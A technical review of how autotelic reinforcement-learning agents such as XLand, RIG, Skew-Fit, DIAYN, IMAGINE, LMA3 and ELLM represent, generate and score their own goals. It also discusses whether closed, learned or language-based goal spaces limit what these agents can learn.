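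In practice, Stooke and colleagues limited formulas to at most three options of three predicates each. They calculate that this allows more than 10^18 distinct goals and more than 10^37 two-player games. This is a small fraction of what the predicates could express, since formulas of any length over 100 independent conditions would give 2^(2^100) goals. On the board, the same limit would exclude only one of the 128 goals, "an even number of pairs touch", which needs four options.

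In XLand, the agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives its goal as an input. It learns from the reward during training but never observes it, so it has to recognise success from what it sees. A separate generator, rather than the agent, chooses the goals. It proposes tasks and keeps those where random actions score badly and the agent usually does better than random but rarely scores highly. Removing this filter cut performance by about 65% in one experiment. XLand therefore shows what a policy can learn to reach in a closed goal space, but doesn't test which goals an agent would choose for itself.

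The test set contained 11,746 tasks that the agent had not trained on. After five generations of training, the agent scored at least once in 95% of them, and a person could not have solved the rest either. Scoring once is a low bar, because the agent only has to be in a rewarding state for one step out of 900. A stricter measure compared the agent's score with the best that a mixture of trained agents could achieve. The agent reached 112% of that reference on the median task and 82% at the tenth percentile. These two percentages are relative to other agents, and nobody knows the best possible scores.

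Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The agent was in a rewarding state for an average of 585 of the 900 steps, which is at least 65% of the best possible result. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor in a world without ramps. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper level, perhaps partly by luck, then froze the slab in place and walked up. It failed when it needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms it could not escape, a danger absent from training.

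AdA, the successor, has the same form of goal, but its worlds are harder to predict. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, added production rules to them. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. Some of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials on a task and keeps its memory between them, but its network's weights don't change. On unseen tasks written by people, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

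The new space has over 10^40 possible tasks. This can't be compared directly with XLand's 10^37, which counts games but not the worlds they are played in. AdA's goals were still yes-or-no conditions on the state, written in a language its designers supplied, and the added variety came from what could happen in the world.

Recent work often keeps the goals fixed in the same way. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) moved the idea to flat grids that run quickly on graphics processors. It stores each goal as an ID number from a fixed list, followed by the objects it applies to. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested agents on 1,000 tasks from this collection. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses these tasks but doesn't tell the agent its goal, so the agent has to work it out from the objects it sees, the effects of its actions and a single reward at the end of the episode.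 Work on target states has continued too, and *GCHR* (2025) still uses hindsight relabelling.

### Is a large closed space enough?

In their survey, Colas and colleagues discuss DECSTR and XLand together with the older systems that use target positions. They conclude that the agents in all of these systems can only draw goals from a "pre-defined bounded space", and that this falls short of what an autotelic agent should do. By the definition of a closed goal space, this is correct, even when the space contains 10^18 goals or the agent's list of goals grows from 0 to 35.

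A closed space may still be large enough for broad skill. An agent cannot practise 10^18 goals one by one, so it has to learn skills that carry over, such as how to search a room or how to tell that it has succeeded. Results from XLand give this some support. When Stooke and colleagues gave the trained agent about 30 minutes of extra practice on individual hand-written tasks, its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. An agent that started from scratch with the same practice reached 9% and never scored on most of the tasks. On one task, which required leading another player onto a particular floor, the trained agent failed completely before the extra practice and succeeded consistently afterwards.

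All of these tests, including the ones people wrote by hand, used goals made from the original predicates. They measure how well skill transfers between goals within that vocabulary, but not whether it would extend to a relation the vocabulary lacks. If someone wanted the yellow sphere to be inside a container, XLand's agent might well be capable of the movements, but it would have no input for that goal. A fixed vocabulary makes limits on the agent's goals comparatively easy to enforce, but a designer has to add every new kind of goal.

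The reply also assumes that the space stays large relative to the learner. AdA had far more possible tasks than it could ever attempt, yet Hughes and colleagues observed that its novelty began to level off. An agent can run short of things to learn even in a space with an enormous number of combinations, because many of them require the same skills. Holding a purple sphere near a yellow cube is a different goal from holding a yellow sphere near a purple cube, but an agent that can do one has little left to learn about the other.

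## Does a goal space learned from experience reach beyond experience?

With predicates, a designer has to think of every relation that a goal can mention. An agent can avoid relying on the designer's list by learning its own description of the scene from camera images and choosing goals within it. The designer supplies a camera and a neural network but doesn't have to define a box or a door. However, a description learned from past images may only produce goals that resemble what those images show.

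### Goals as compressed pictures

The simplest goal of this kind is a picture that the agent must make the scene match. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel gives a poor reward. If a small dark puck lies on a white table, the current and target pictures differ in the same number of pixels whether the puck is ten centimetres from its target position or thirty, as long as the two positions don't overlap. A robot pushing the puck in the right direction would get no higher reward until the puck had nearly arrived.

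Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, measured distance between latent embeddings instead. Their method, known as RIG, relies on a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image s into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. Training maximizes

E[log p(s | z)] − β · D_KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

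The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. In the second, q(z | s) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the image, and p(z) is a standard bell curve in each dimension. D_KL measures how much the two distributions differ, and β sets the weight given to that difference. The second term packs the codes around a common centre, so that a code drawn at random is likely to decode into a plausible picture.

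The agent then trains itself in six steps:

1. It moves at random, collects images and trains the autoencoder on them.
2. It encodes those images and fits a bell curve to the codes, one dimension at a time.
3. At the start of each episode, it draws a code z_g from this curve as its goal.
4. It acts on the code of the current image together with z_g, and rewards itself with −‖e(s) − z_g‖, the negative distance between the code e(s) of the resulting image and the goal.
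5. It relabels stored transitions, using fresh draws from the curve for about half of the training goals and later images from the same trajectory for many of the others.
6. Every so often, it retrains the autoencoder with images from its own attempts.

The last step is necessary because a better policy takes the arm into scenes that the autoencoder was not trained on, and its codes for those scenes may be arbitrary.

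Nair and colleagues tested RIG on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to the position shown in a photograph. After about 25,000 samples of experience, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target over 15 attempts (standard deviation 2.5). Hindsight experience replay, working directly on pixels, left it 14.9 centimetres away. In simulation, a policy trained with two pucks on the table also worked with one or none, a change that a fixed list of coordinates could not handle. People chose the test goals in these experiments, so the results show which goals the agent can reach when asked, but not how varied its own choices were.

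A latent goal is about as specific as a target state. The code describes the whole image, so an agent that wants the puck on the left also has to match the position of the arm in the picture. Goals such as "any two blocks touching", or goals about the route, are no easier to express than they were with coordinates. The autoencoder can also omit small objects, because it is trained to reconstruct pixels and encoding a small object reduces the error only slightly. Two scenes that differ only in that object may then get nearly the same code, and the agent would count itself successful with the object in the wrong place.

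### Which goals to practise

RIG draws goals in proportion to how often similar images have occurred, so it favours familiar goals. Two other methods change the sampling, one based on difficulty and the other on rarity.

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held et al., 2017) introduced GoalGAN, which keeps goals that the agent reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent gets almost no reward to learn from on harder goals and has little left to learn from easier ones. After each round of practice, the method labels every attempted goal as inside or outside the range. It then trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to recognise goals inside the range, and the generator learns to turn random noise into new goals that the discriminator accepts. Before the first round, the generator learns to imitate positions that the untrained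 policy visits, because most other goals would be too hard at that stage.

GoalGAN's goals were positions in coordinates that the designer supplied, so it learned the support of the goal space and the sampling distribution but not the embedding. In one test, a point agent had to learn to reach every part of a maze with several paths. Its average success rate over all feasible goals was 1.4% after the first round, 53% after ten, 78% after thirty and 98% after a hundred. In a different maze, with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 20% of the generated goals were in the intended range of difficulty. The method still learned faster than a version that ignored difficulty and imitated every goal the agent had attempted, so a generator apparently doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful.

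For images, a uniform choice of goals is hard even to define, because most arrays of pixels aren't pictures of anything. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, approach it indirectly. Their agent collects images, gives rare ones more weight, and trains its goal generator on the reweighted collection. If q(s) is the current generator's probability density for image s, the weight is

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α < 0.

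The method divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the chance of picking that image. If 90% of a robot's images show a closed door and 10% an open one, and the generator has learned these proportions exactly, then α = −1 makes the two kinds of image equally common in the new training set. With α = −0.5, open doors rise from 10% to 25%, and with α = 0, nothing changes. An α closer to 0 is slower but depends less on the generator's estimates being right.

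Pong and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The set of valid states must be bounded, and in every round the policy must have some chance of ending in any of them. The states it reaches must have at least as much entropy as the goals it sets, which rules out a policy that stays put whatever its goal. Small changes in the goal distribution must cause only small changes in what follows, and each round must supply an unlimited number of samples. The generator can be inexact if its log densities correlate positively with the true ones and α is close enough to zero.

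The second condition assumes that the hardest part of exploration is already solved. If a robot has never opened the door, the condition requires that the door sometimes opens anyway. Reweighting only makes rare images in the collection more common, so it can't supply one that is missing.

This condition held well enough on a real door. Pong and colleagues trained one robot with RIG alone and another with RIG and Skew-Fit, both from images and without a reward for opening the door. The robot with RIG alone started to open the door only after five hours. The robot with Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%. A simulated arm showed a similar effect. Once it had lifted an object a few times by chance, it began to set itself lifting goals and lifted the object more and more often, whereas with most other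 methods the rate of lifting stayed nearly constant.

### The convex hull of the past

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* claims that agents of this kind can only sample goals within the convex hull of the embeddings of goals they have already encountered, and that this drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

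Taken literally, the claim is false for RIG, because a bell curve has no edges and sometimes produces codes outside the hull. Suppose the codes of past images are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each dimension. A bell curve with the same mean and spread puts about 8% of its draws outside that range. With ten independent dimensions, about 58% of draws have at least one number outside it.

Some of these draws may be useful. If one dimension follows the puck's position, and the puck has only been between 0 and 50 centimetres from the edge, the agent may draw a code for 55 centimetres. Its reward then keeps rising as the puck passes 50, so it practises something new. This works only if the encoder gives sensible codes to images unlike any it has trained on, and there is no guarantee that it will.

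The hull also includes many outcomes that the agent has never met, and some that no agent could reach. Suppose one arrangement of the board has the red block in column 1 and the green block in column 3 of the same row, and another has the two swapped. Averaging their coordinates puts both blocks in the same cell in column 2, which the rules forbid. In a U-shaped maze, the average of a point in one arm and a point in the other may lie inside the wall between them. Averages of image codes can fail in the same way, decoding into a picture with two faint pucks instead of one. GoalGAN partly corrects for this because goals that the agent never reaches become negative examples for the discriminator. RIG has no such check, so it practises towards an impossible picture as readily as towards any other. An engineer can decode a goal and look at it, but a blurred picture is hard to check against a rule.

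The more important objection is that every new state adds a point to the hull, so a limit that holds in one round may not hold in the next. The clearest evidence comes from a small experiment in *Skew-Fit*. An agent started each episode in one of four connected rooms, in a world 11 units across. Its policy was nearly perfect, reaching each goal with a small random error (a standard deviation of 0.06 units). This error was too small to carry it from room to room, so it could only spread out by setting goals farther from the start. Its goals stayed mostly near the starting point when it sampled them evenly from past experience, but soon covered all four rooms almost uniformly with Skew-Fit. The hull of the positions it saw first would have excluded most of that area.

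The survey's claim therefore fairly describes what a generator tends to propose at a given moment, but it doesn't set a limit on the whole of training. In the long run, the goals are limited more by which states the agent can reach and its camera can tell apart. The survey is still right that a model of past images is a poor source of goals that differ in kind from those images. Goals expressed as sentences can avoid this problem, since words can be combined to describe an outcome that no image has shown.

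### Half a board

On the ten-by-ten board, an agent that has only seen the three blocks in the left half can know at most the 117,600 left-half arrangements, 12.1% of the total. If these arrangements are written as coordinates, averaging them never puts a block in the right half. The agent doesn't need to see every left-half arrangement, because a generator that has learned where each block can be will recombine the positions. If it learned each block's position separately, it would have 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 combinations to draw from. About 6% of those would be impossible because they put at least two blocks in one cell.

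A single move can take one block across the middle. Exactly half of all arrangements (485,100) have at most one block in the right half, and 87.9% (852,600) have at most two. Moving a third block across makes the rest reachable. The boundary would hardly hinder an untrained agent, since 150 of its 291 possible moves from any left-half arrangement take a block across.

A skilled agent could be more confined than an unskilled one. If its generator proposed only left-half arrangements and its policy always went straight to them, no block would ever cross the middle, and the generator would never receive an image that changed its proposals. The goal space grows only if the agent misses its goals, explores on the way to them or draws goals slightly beyond what it has seen. Misses become rarer as the policy improves, which may be why the nearly perfect policy in the four rooms stayed near its starting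 point until its goals were skewed towards the edge of what it had explored.

Physical limits are harder to overcome. If glass covered the right half of the board, the agent could still reach only 117,600 arrangements, however it chose its goals. If it could move only the red block, it could add just 50 arrangements, one for each cell on the right. Like DECSTR's list of configurations, a learned goal space can grow only within limits already set by the agent's body, its camera and the world.

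An encoder trained beforehand on other people's photographs or videos could give a meaningful code to a room the robot has never entered, so a person could set a photograph of that room as a goal. The agent's own proposals would stay the same if it still drew them from codes of its own past images. To propose goals beyond its experience, it would also have to draw them from the other people's images, many of which would show things its arm could not do. An encoder trained to recognise objects might also give almost the same code to a half-open door and a fully open one, so the distance between codes would be a poor measure of a robot's progress in learning to open doors.

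### Fifty skills without a description

An agent can also do without target pictures and learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call their version DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a number z from a fixed list, say 1 to 50, with equal probability, and the policy takes z as an input. Behaviour number 7 has no meaning at first. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates which number the agent drew. The agent's reward is

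r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number and p(z) is 1/50. If the discriminator is certain and correct, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9. At 50% certainty it is about 3.2, and if the discriminator can only guess, it is 0. The agent does well by visiting states that give its number away, and over time each number comes to stand for a behaviour. In the terms of the autotelic loop, z is the goal embedding and the discriminator is a learned scoring function.

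Training on this reward increases the mutual information between the numbers and the states,

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill number before anyone sees a state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With N skills, H(Z) can't exceed log N and H(Z | S) can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most log N. For 50 skills that is about 5.6 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for choosing among all the exact arrangements on the board. The designer fixes the number of goals by choosing N, but training determines what each goal is.

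A goal space learned from experience can be surprisingly rich. Without any reward for moving, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A one-legged hopper learned some skills that scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping test, where algorithms trained on the test's own reward typically score between 1,000 and 3,000. A four-legged robot learned to walk along many curved paths, but not in a straight line.

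Drawing the skill numbers evenly also matters. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned how often to use each skill and came to favour the few that were already distinctive. The others got less practice and stayed hard to tell apart. When Eysenbach and colleagues reproduced this, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

People can't readily ask for a particular outcome from such a list. They have to watch the skills to learn which behavior each number produces, or show an example and use the discriminator to find the closest skill. With the second method, the half cheetah imitated three of four demonstrations but failed at a handstand, presumably because none of its skills resembled one.

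DIAYN's mutual information objective alone gives the agent little reason to explore unfamiliar territory, even though distant states are easy to distinguish. Two skills that keep the red block in neighbouring cells are as easy to tell apart as two that roam over opposite halves of the board, and both pairs reach the maximum mutual information of log 2. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes the same objection more generally, using two sets of skills that have equal mutual information although one explores better. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a separate problem with judging skills by single states. Two skills may take clearly different routes to the same end state, and that state then gives no information about which skill the agent was using.

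*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) shows that the reward can discourage exploration. Familiar states can earn up to log N, where N is the number of skills, but a state that no skill has visited earns 0 because the discriminator has no data linking it to any skill. In a maze with narrow passages, the methods tested mostly divided up the first room and did not get beyond the area covered by a policy with random weights. Past experience limits the agent more tightly here than it did with latent images, because the reward itself favours staying in familiar states.

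This evidence counts only partly against DIAYN, because the maze experiment used a variant without the method's bonus for random actions. That bonus pushes skills apart by rewarding each one for acting as randomly as possible while remaining distinguishable from the others. When Eysenbach and colleagues increased the bonus for an agent moving as a point in an open box, its skills covered more of the space, until the bonus became so large that the skills were hard to tell apart. In another test, the agent learned to leave a corridor because its skills could separate in the room beyond. The bonus probably helps less in a maze where the way out requires a long, precise sequence of moves.

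Campos and colleagues propose separating exploration from skill learning. Their agent first obtains a wide sample of states, then uses an autoencoder to divide the sample among skills, and finally trains a policy to reach each part. In the same maze, this agent covered far more ground. The result depends on where the sample comes from, which may be a separate exploration policy, a set of recordings or an oracle that knows every valid state. If it comes from an oracle, a designer has in effect supplied the support of the goal space.

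### Novelty that no action controls

Rewarding variety causes a problem when the agent can't control some of it. For example, a robot might be able to either place a box in one of ten positions on a table or turn its camera to a screen that shows one of 1,000 patterns at random. Of the 1,010 distinct images, 1,000 show the screen, so if Skew-Fit worked perfectly and the encoder could tell the patterns apart, about 99% of the robot's goals would be patterns it cannot choose. The convergence argument doesn't rule this out, because the screen makes the observed states as varied as the goals even though the robot doesn't control the patterns.

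The full mutual information doesn't have this problem. A random pattern shows that the robot looked at the screen but not which pattern it was aiming for, so all the patterns together count as one outcome. DIAYN's discriminator ignores them for the same reason. Skew-Fit does have the problem because its sampler only maximizes the variety of goals, and the policy has to learn to reach them.

Sampling by difficulty removes some of these goals and keeps others. With 1,000 patterns, the robot would match its goal about once in 1,000 attempts, and GoalGAN, with its 10% threshold, would discard the goal as too hard. But if a lamp comes on in a random half of episodes and every goal specifies whether it is on, a robot that places the box perfectly will still succeed only half the time. GoalGAN would keep these goals for practice indefinitely, even though the robot had nothing left to learn.

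As the survey points out, learning progress helps with this, because a success rate that stays at 50% shows no progress. The survey also mentions a method by Kovač and co-workers that steers goal sampling towards the parts of the goal space the agent can control. The robot would still need some attempts at the lamp to tell that practice made no difference.

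## How far do sentences widen the range of goals?

A goal written as a sentence can leave out details of the scene. A robot can achieve the goal "Put the box on the left of the table" whether a lamp is on or off and wherever its arm ends up, so it doesn't have to match details that it can't control. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer sentences over images as goals. Their other reason is that an agent can recombine the words of familiar goals to describe outcomes it has never produced. However, many of these new sentences will describe outcomes that the agent could never produce.

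When goals are coordinates, an agent can test for success simply by measuring a distance. Sentences have no such simple test, so an agent that aims at them needs some way to tell whether they came true. It also needs some way to write new ones, and either ability can limit its range of goals.

### Swapping words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called IMAGINE, which makes new goals by swapping words in sentences it has heard. It acts in a flat simulated world, where a hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Each scene contains three objects from a list of 32 types, such as dog, cactus, sofa and water. A small grammar describes the 256 achievable goals, which include "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow any red thing".

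The agent starts with no goals and no knowledge of the language. At the end of each episode, a simulated partner, a script standing in for a parent, lists every sentence that is true of the final scene, except for 64 that it never uses. The agent adds these sentences to its list of goals and uses them to train a classifier, which then supplies the reward. Sentences the partner used count as successes for that scene, and known sentences it left out count as failures. The classifier also makes hindsight relabelling possible, because the agent can use it to check a stored scene against a few dozen candidate sentences and look for one that fits.

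After 6,000 episodes, the agent starts to make up half of its goals, while the other half are sentences it has heard. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, because the two sentences differ only in that word. It can then change "grasp green tree" to "grow green tree".

The trained agents succeeded 95% of the time on goals the partner had described. On the 64 held-out goals, they succeeded 76% of the time if they had practised imagined goals and 51% if they had not. These are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

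Most of the gain probably comes from plants. Animals in this world grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The partner describes animals growing but never mentions that plants can. At first, the agents treated plants like animals and were as likely to bring food as water. Once "grow green tree" became a goal, they practised it, and the classifier rewarded only the attempts with water, because it had learned from animals that growing means getting bigger. The agents gradually shifted towards water.

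Of the 64 held-out sentences, 44 are about growing a plant or an unspecified living thing. Another 8 contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, and the other 12 are new combinations that the agents handled well from the start. An agent that always managed the 12, managed the 44 half the time and never managed the 8 would succeed on 34 of the 64, or 53%, which is close to the 51% for agents without imagined goals. The rise to 76% therefore seems to come mainly from one new fact about the familiar verb "grow", which the agents discovered without any hint from the partner.

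By the end of training, word-swapping had produced 136 sentences that the partner never used, including 56 of the 64 held-out goals (a coverage of 87%). Colas and colleagues report that 45% of the imagined goals are achievable (the precision), although 56 out of 136 is 41%. The other 80 sentences include "go bottom top" and "grow red lamp", and the agents did try to grow furniture by bringing it supplies.

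Despite this much nonsense, the agents did about as well as others that received a perfect list of the held-out goals. With twice as many unachievable sentences, however, the improvement on held-out goals was no longer significant. Random strings of known words didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more goals.

The partner helped the agents a lot by supplying the scene with the objects mentioned in each chosen goal and describing every outcome it was allowed to describe. Imagined goals still brought a significant gain when the partner was present only for the first 10% of episodes. When the same amount of help was spread over all of training, agents with imagined goals only matched agents that had a full-time partner and no imagination.

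### 328 sentences

IMAGINE can aim for outcomes unlike any it has experienced, but its goal space is still closed. It makes new goals by replacing one word in a sentence its partner supplied, so the new sentences never introduce new words or run longer than the partner's. The partner uses 192 sentences and swapping adds 136, for a total of 328, and the agent has no way to write more.

Applying the rule again to the agent's own inventions wouldn't open the space. The partner uses 49 different words and no sentence longer than four words, so there are at most

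49 + 49² + 49³ + 49⁴ = 5,884,900

possible sentences, nearly all of them gibberish. None of them contains the word "flower". A goal can thus be out of distribution, in the sense that nothing like it has happened before, and still belong to a space that the designer fixed. A person in the partner's place could open the space by using new words, but the new vocabulary would then come from that person rather than from the agent.

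Counting sentences overstates the number of goals, because different sentences can describe the same outcome. Suppose an agent on the board knows the sentence "put the red block next to the green block" and can replace the colours with any two of the three available. It can write six sentences, but they have only three meanings, since "red next to green" describes the same outcome as "green next to red". If the agent could also use "and", "or" and "not" in sentences of any length, it could write infinitely many sentences, but they would have only the 128 meanings that the three touching predicates allow.

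IMAGINE's own classifier could not score even the three basic meanings. It processes each object separately, along with the position of the agent's hand, and outputs success if any one object fits the sentence. Whether two blocks touch, however, depends on both of them. Processing objects separately does help skills carry over from one object to another. An agent whose policy processed the whole scene at once reached only about 15% of the held-out goals, and imagined goals made no significant difference. Colas and colleagues suggest relations between objects as a future extension, which would require changing the classifier as well as the grammar.

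### A language model as the partner

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the scripted partner and the word-swapping rule with a language model. Its agent, LMA3, acts in a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. At each of the 25 steps in an episode, the agent reads a description of its situation and chooses from roughly 30 to 50 actions, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato.

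The same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, does three jobs:

- As relabeller, it reads the record of an episode and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, with the step at which it completed each one.
- As judge, it reads the record again and decides whether the agent really achieved those things, along with any goals it was pursuing.
- As goal generator, it starts work after 4,000 episodes. It reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a more ambitious goal made up of two to four of them.

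One proposed goal was to rearrange an apple and a potato inside the kitchen cupboard. The model divided this into picking up each item and putting it in the cupboard. Because the judge reads the whole episode, goals can also depend on the order or number of actions. Examples are cooking an onion before cutting a pepper and using the oven for the second time, neither of which a single target state could express.

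LMA3 learns in a deliberately crude way. For each description, it stores the shortest sequence of actions that the language model judged to have achieved it, then replays that sequence to pursue the goal later. This works because the kitchen starts every episode in the same state and actions always have the same effects. The experiment therefore tests which goals a language model can write and score, but provides little evidence about whether an agent could reach them in a changing world.

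To test LMA3, the researchers wrote 69 goals by applying each type of action to each suitable object, and included a recipe from the kitchen's cookbook. LMA3 never saw the list. After training, the researchers searched its stored action sequences with an exact, hand-coded check and found that it could achieve 98% of the goals. LMA3 had sometimes done what a goal required without describing it in those terms, so a person who asked for the goals by name before this search would have got a lower success rate.

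The 98% is also weak evidence for the goal generator. A version of LMA3 without it scored 98% too, and an agent with no language model, trained directly on the 69 goals with exact scoring, reached 100%. Simple exploration was enough to find these outcomes. The language model contributed by recognising and naming them without the researchers' list.

### Nine thousand descriptions

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct descriptions of things it had achieved, about 130 times the number of hand-written goals. However, several descriptions can refer to the same outcome, because the relabeller uses synonyms freely. For example, "put the potato in the cupboard" and "place the potato in the kitchen cabinet" count as two descriptions.

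The researchers also measured variety by grouping the goals by the stem of their first word, usually a verb. If p_s is the share of goals with stem s, one of their measures is

D = exp(−Σ p_s ln p_s).

Four stems that occur equally often give D = 4. If one stem accounts for 97% of goals and the other three for 1% each, D falls to about 1.2. D is less sensitive to small changes in wording than a count of strings, but Colas and colleagues caution that "grab" and "pick up" have different stems even though they can describe the same behaviour. A stricter count would treat two sentences as one goal if exactly the same episodes satisfied both.

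The examples in the relabeller's prompt had a large effect on the variety of goals. The researchers first used 11 simple descriptions, such as "roast a white onion". They then replaced these with 11 more elaborate ones, some of which combined several actions or named a category, such as "an orange ingredient", instead of a carrot or a pepper. The number of distinct descriptions the relabeller produced rose sharply, as did the share that combined several actions, but its use of category words rose only slightly. Changing the examples increased variety more than introducing the goal generator, which had only a small effect.

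The generator's own goals all involved preparing a meal, and varied only in the ingredients or in a requirement, such as that the dish be vegetarian or colourful. Colas and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to the narrowness of the kitchen. The kitchen offers few kinds of activity, but with 30 to 50 choices at each of 25 steps, it allows between 10^37 and 10^42 sequences of actions. The model could have proposed sorting the ingredients by colour or moving everything out of the fridge. What it had learned about how people use kitchens may have limited its proposals as much as the kitchen did. An experiment with one kitchen and one model can't separate these explanations.

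### When the judge makes mistakes

In 100 episodes labeled by humans, the judge missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. How much these errors matter depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts at difficult goals and truly succeeds in 100 of them. The judge accepts 91 of those, but it also accepts 81 of the 900 failures. It therefore reports 172 successes, of which 81, or 47%, are false. If p is the true success rate and the judge errs at rate e in both directions, the false share of reported successes is

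e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p].

Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also reports success for 10% of failed attempts. About 9% of its reported successes are false when the agent achieves the goal in half of its attempts, but about 91% are false when the agent achieves it in 1% of them. The judge's reports of success are therefore least reliable for goals that the agent has barely begun to learn, which are often the most useful ones to practise.

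The 9% is uncertain because it comes from only 44 failures, about four of which the judge accepted by mistake. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to about 21%. The calculation also applies better to goals the agent attempts than to the relabeller's descriptions. The relabeller describes what has just happened, so much more than 10% of its descriptions should be true.

Mistakes can persist in LMA3's memory. The agent keeps the shortest sequence of actions for each goal, so if the judge wrongly accepts a short sequence, it may replace a longer one that works. A second check by the same language model offers limited protection, since the model may repeat as judge the mistake it made as relabeller.

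The judge was a 2023 model, so its error rate is not a good estimate for current models. A better judge would still have this problem with goals that the agent reaches more rarely. If a judge errs 1% of the time and the agent reaches a goal once in 100 attempts, half of the successes the judge reports will be false.

### A limited set of captions

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to propose goals but not to judge them. Their method, ELLM, gives the model a description of the agent's situation and asks what to do next. It can answer with any string of words. A separate captioner then describes each step the agent takes, and the agent earns a reward if the caption is close enough to one of the proposed goals:

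R = Δ(caption, goal) if Δ(caption, goal) > T, and 0 otherwise.

Here, T is a threshold and Δ is the cosine similarity between numerical codes for the two sentences, which measures how closely the codes point in the same direction. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode, so that it doesn't keep repeating an easy one.

The captioner limits which goals the agent can score. If it can produce only 100 different captions, the agent can distinguish at most 100 kinds of step, however many goals the language model writes. On the board, if the captions describe which blocks touch but not where they are, the agent could never confirm "put the red block in a corner". In the LMA3 paper, Colas and colleagues criticise ELLM for this limit and for considering only goals that can be confirmed from a single moment. ELLM's captions therefore work much like a fixed list of predicates,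 even though its proposed goals are open-ended.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They judged 64.9% of the proposed goals to be sensible, achievable and suited to the situation. Another 13.6% didn't fit the situation, 16.4% lacked common sense and 5% were impossible under the game's rules. None of the goals that earned rewards were impossible, but the share that lacked common sense rose to 32.4%. What an agent practises depends on what it can do and what the scorer accepts, as well as on what the model proposes.

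After this training, which used no reward from the game, the agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents that sought only novelty averaged fewer than three, while an agent with a perfect list of goals and exact scoring reached nine. ELLM's proposals never included making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues point out that such an omission can permanently keep the agent from learning an important skill. When they replaced the exact captioner with one trained on human descriptions, the new captioner often registered achievements that hadn't happened. Performance fell but remained fairly good.

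In Crafter, ELLM agents whose policy didn't receive the proposed goals explored about as well as those whose policy did, possibly because the agent could infer from the situation what would earn a reward. The sentences helped mainly by directing the reward towards sensible behaviour. A policy that receives them is still more useful after training, because a person can give it a new goal.

### Does open-endedness require culture?

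In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argue that agents need to learn from human culture to develop an open-ended range of skills. They observe that agents learning alone mostly set concrete goals, such as making a camera image match a target, and mostly choose outcomes similar to those they have already seen. People, by contrast, inherit words that group different things together, a grammar for describing things nobody has done yet, and stories and customs that suggest what is worth doing.

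The argument draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that adults first guide children through speech, and that children then talk themselves through tasks, at first aloud and eventually silently. IMAGINE follows a simple version of this path. Its partner first describes what happened, the classifier learns to make the same judgements, and the agent can then score goals that the partner never mentioned. The agent gained from a partner who was present only for the first 10% of training, which fits this account. Colas and colleagues suggest language models as imperfect substitutes for a wider culture, since they learn from a vast amount of human writing.

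It is plausible almost by definition that an agent needs contact with people, or with what they have written, to acquire goals that people care about, because nothing in the physics of a kitchen makes a vegetarian dish more worthwhile than a pile of potatoes on a chair. The claim that goals can't be open-ended without culture is harder to defend, since an agent that counts to ever higher numbers keeps finding new goals without any culture. That claim is more convincing if "open-ended" means a continuing supply of goals that people would find interesting, but this definition already partly includes culture. LMA3's 98% doesn't settle the matter, because the agent without a language model reached the same kitchen goals.

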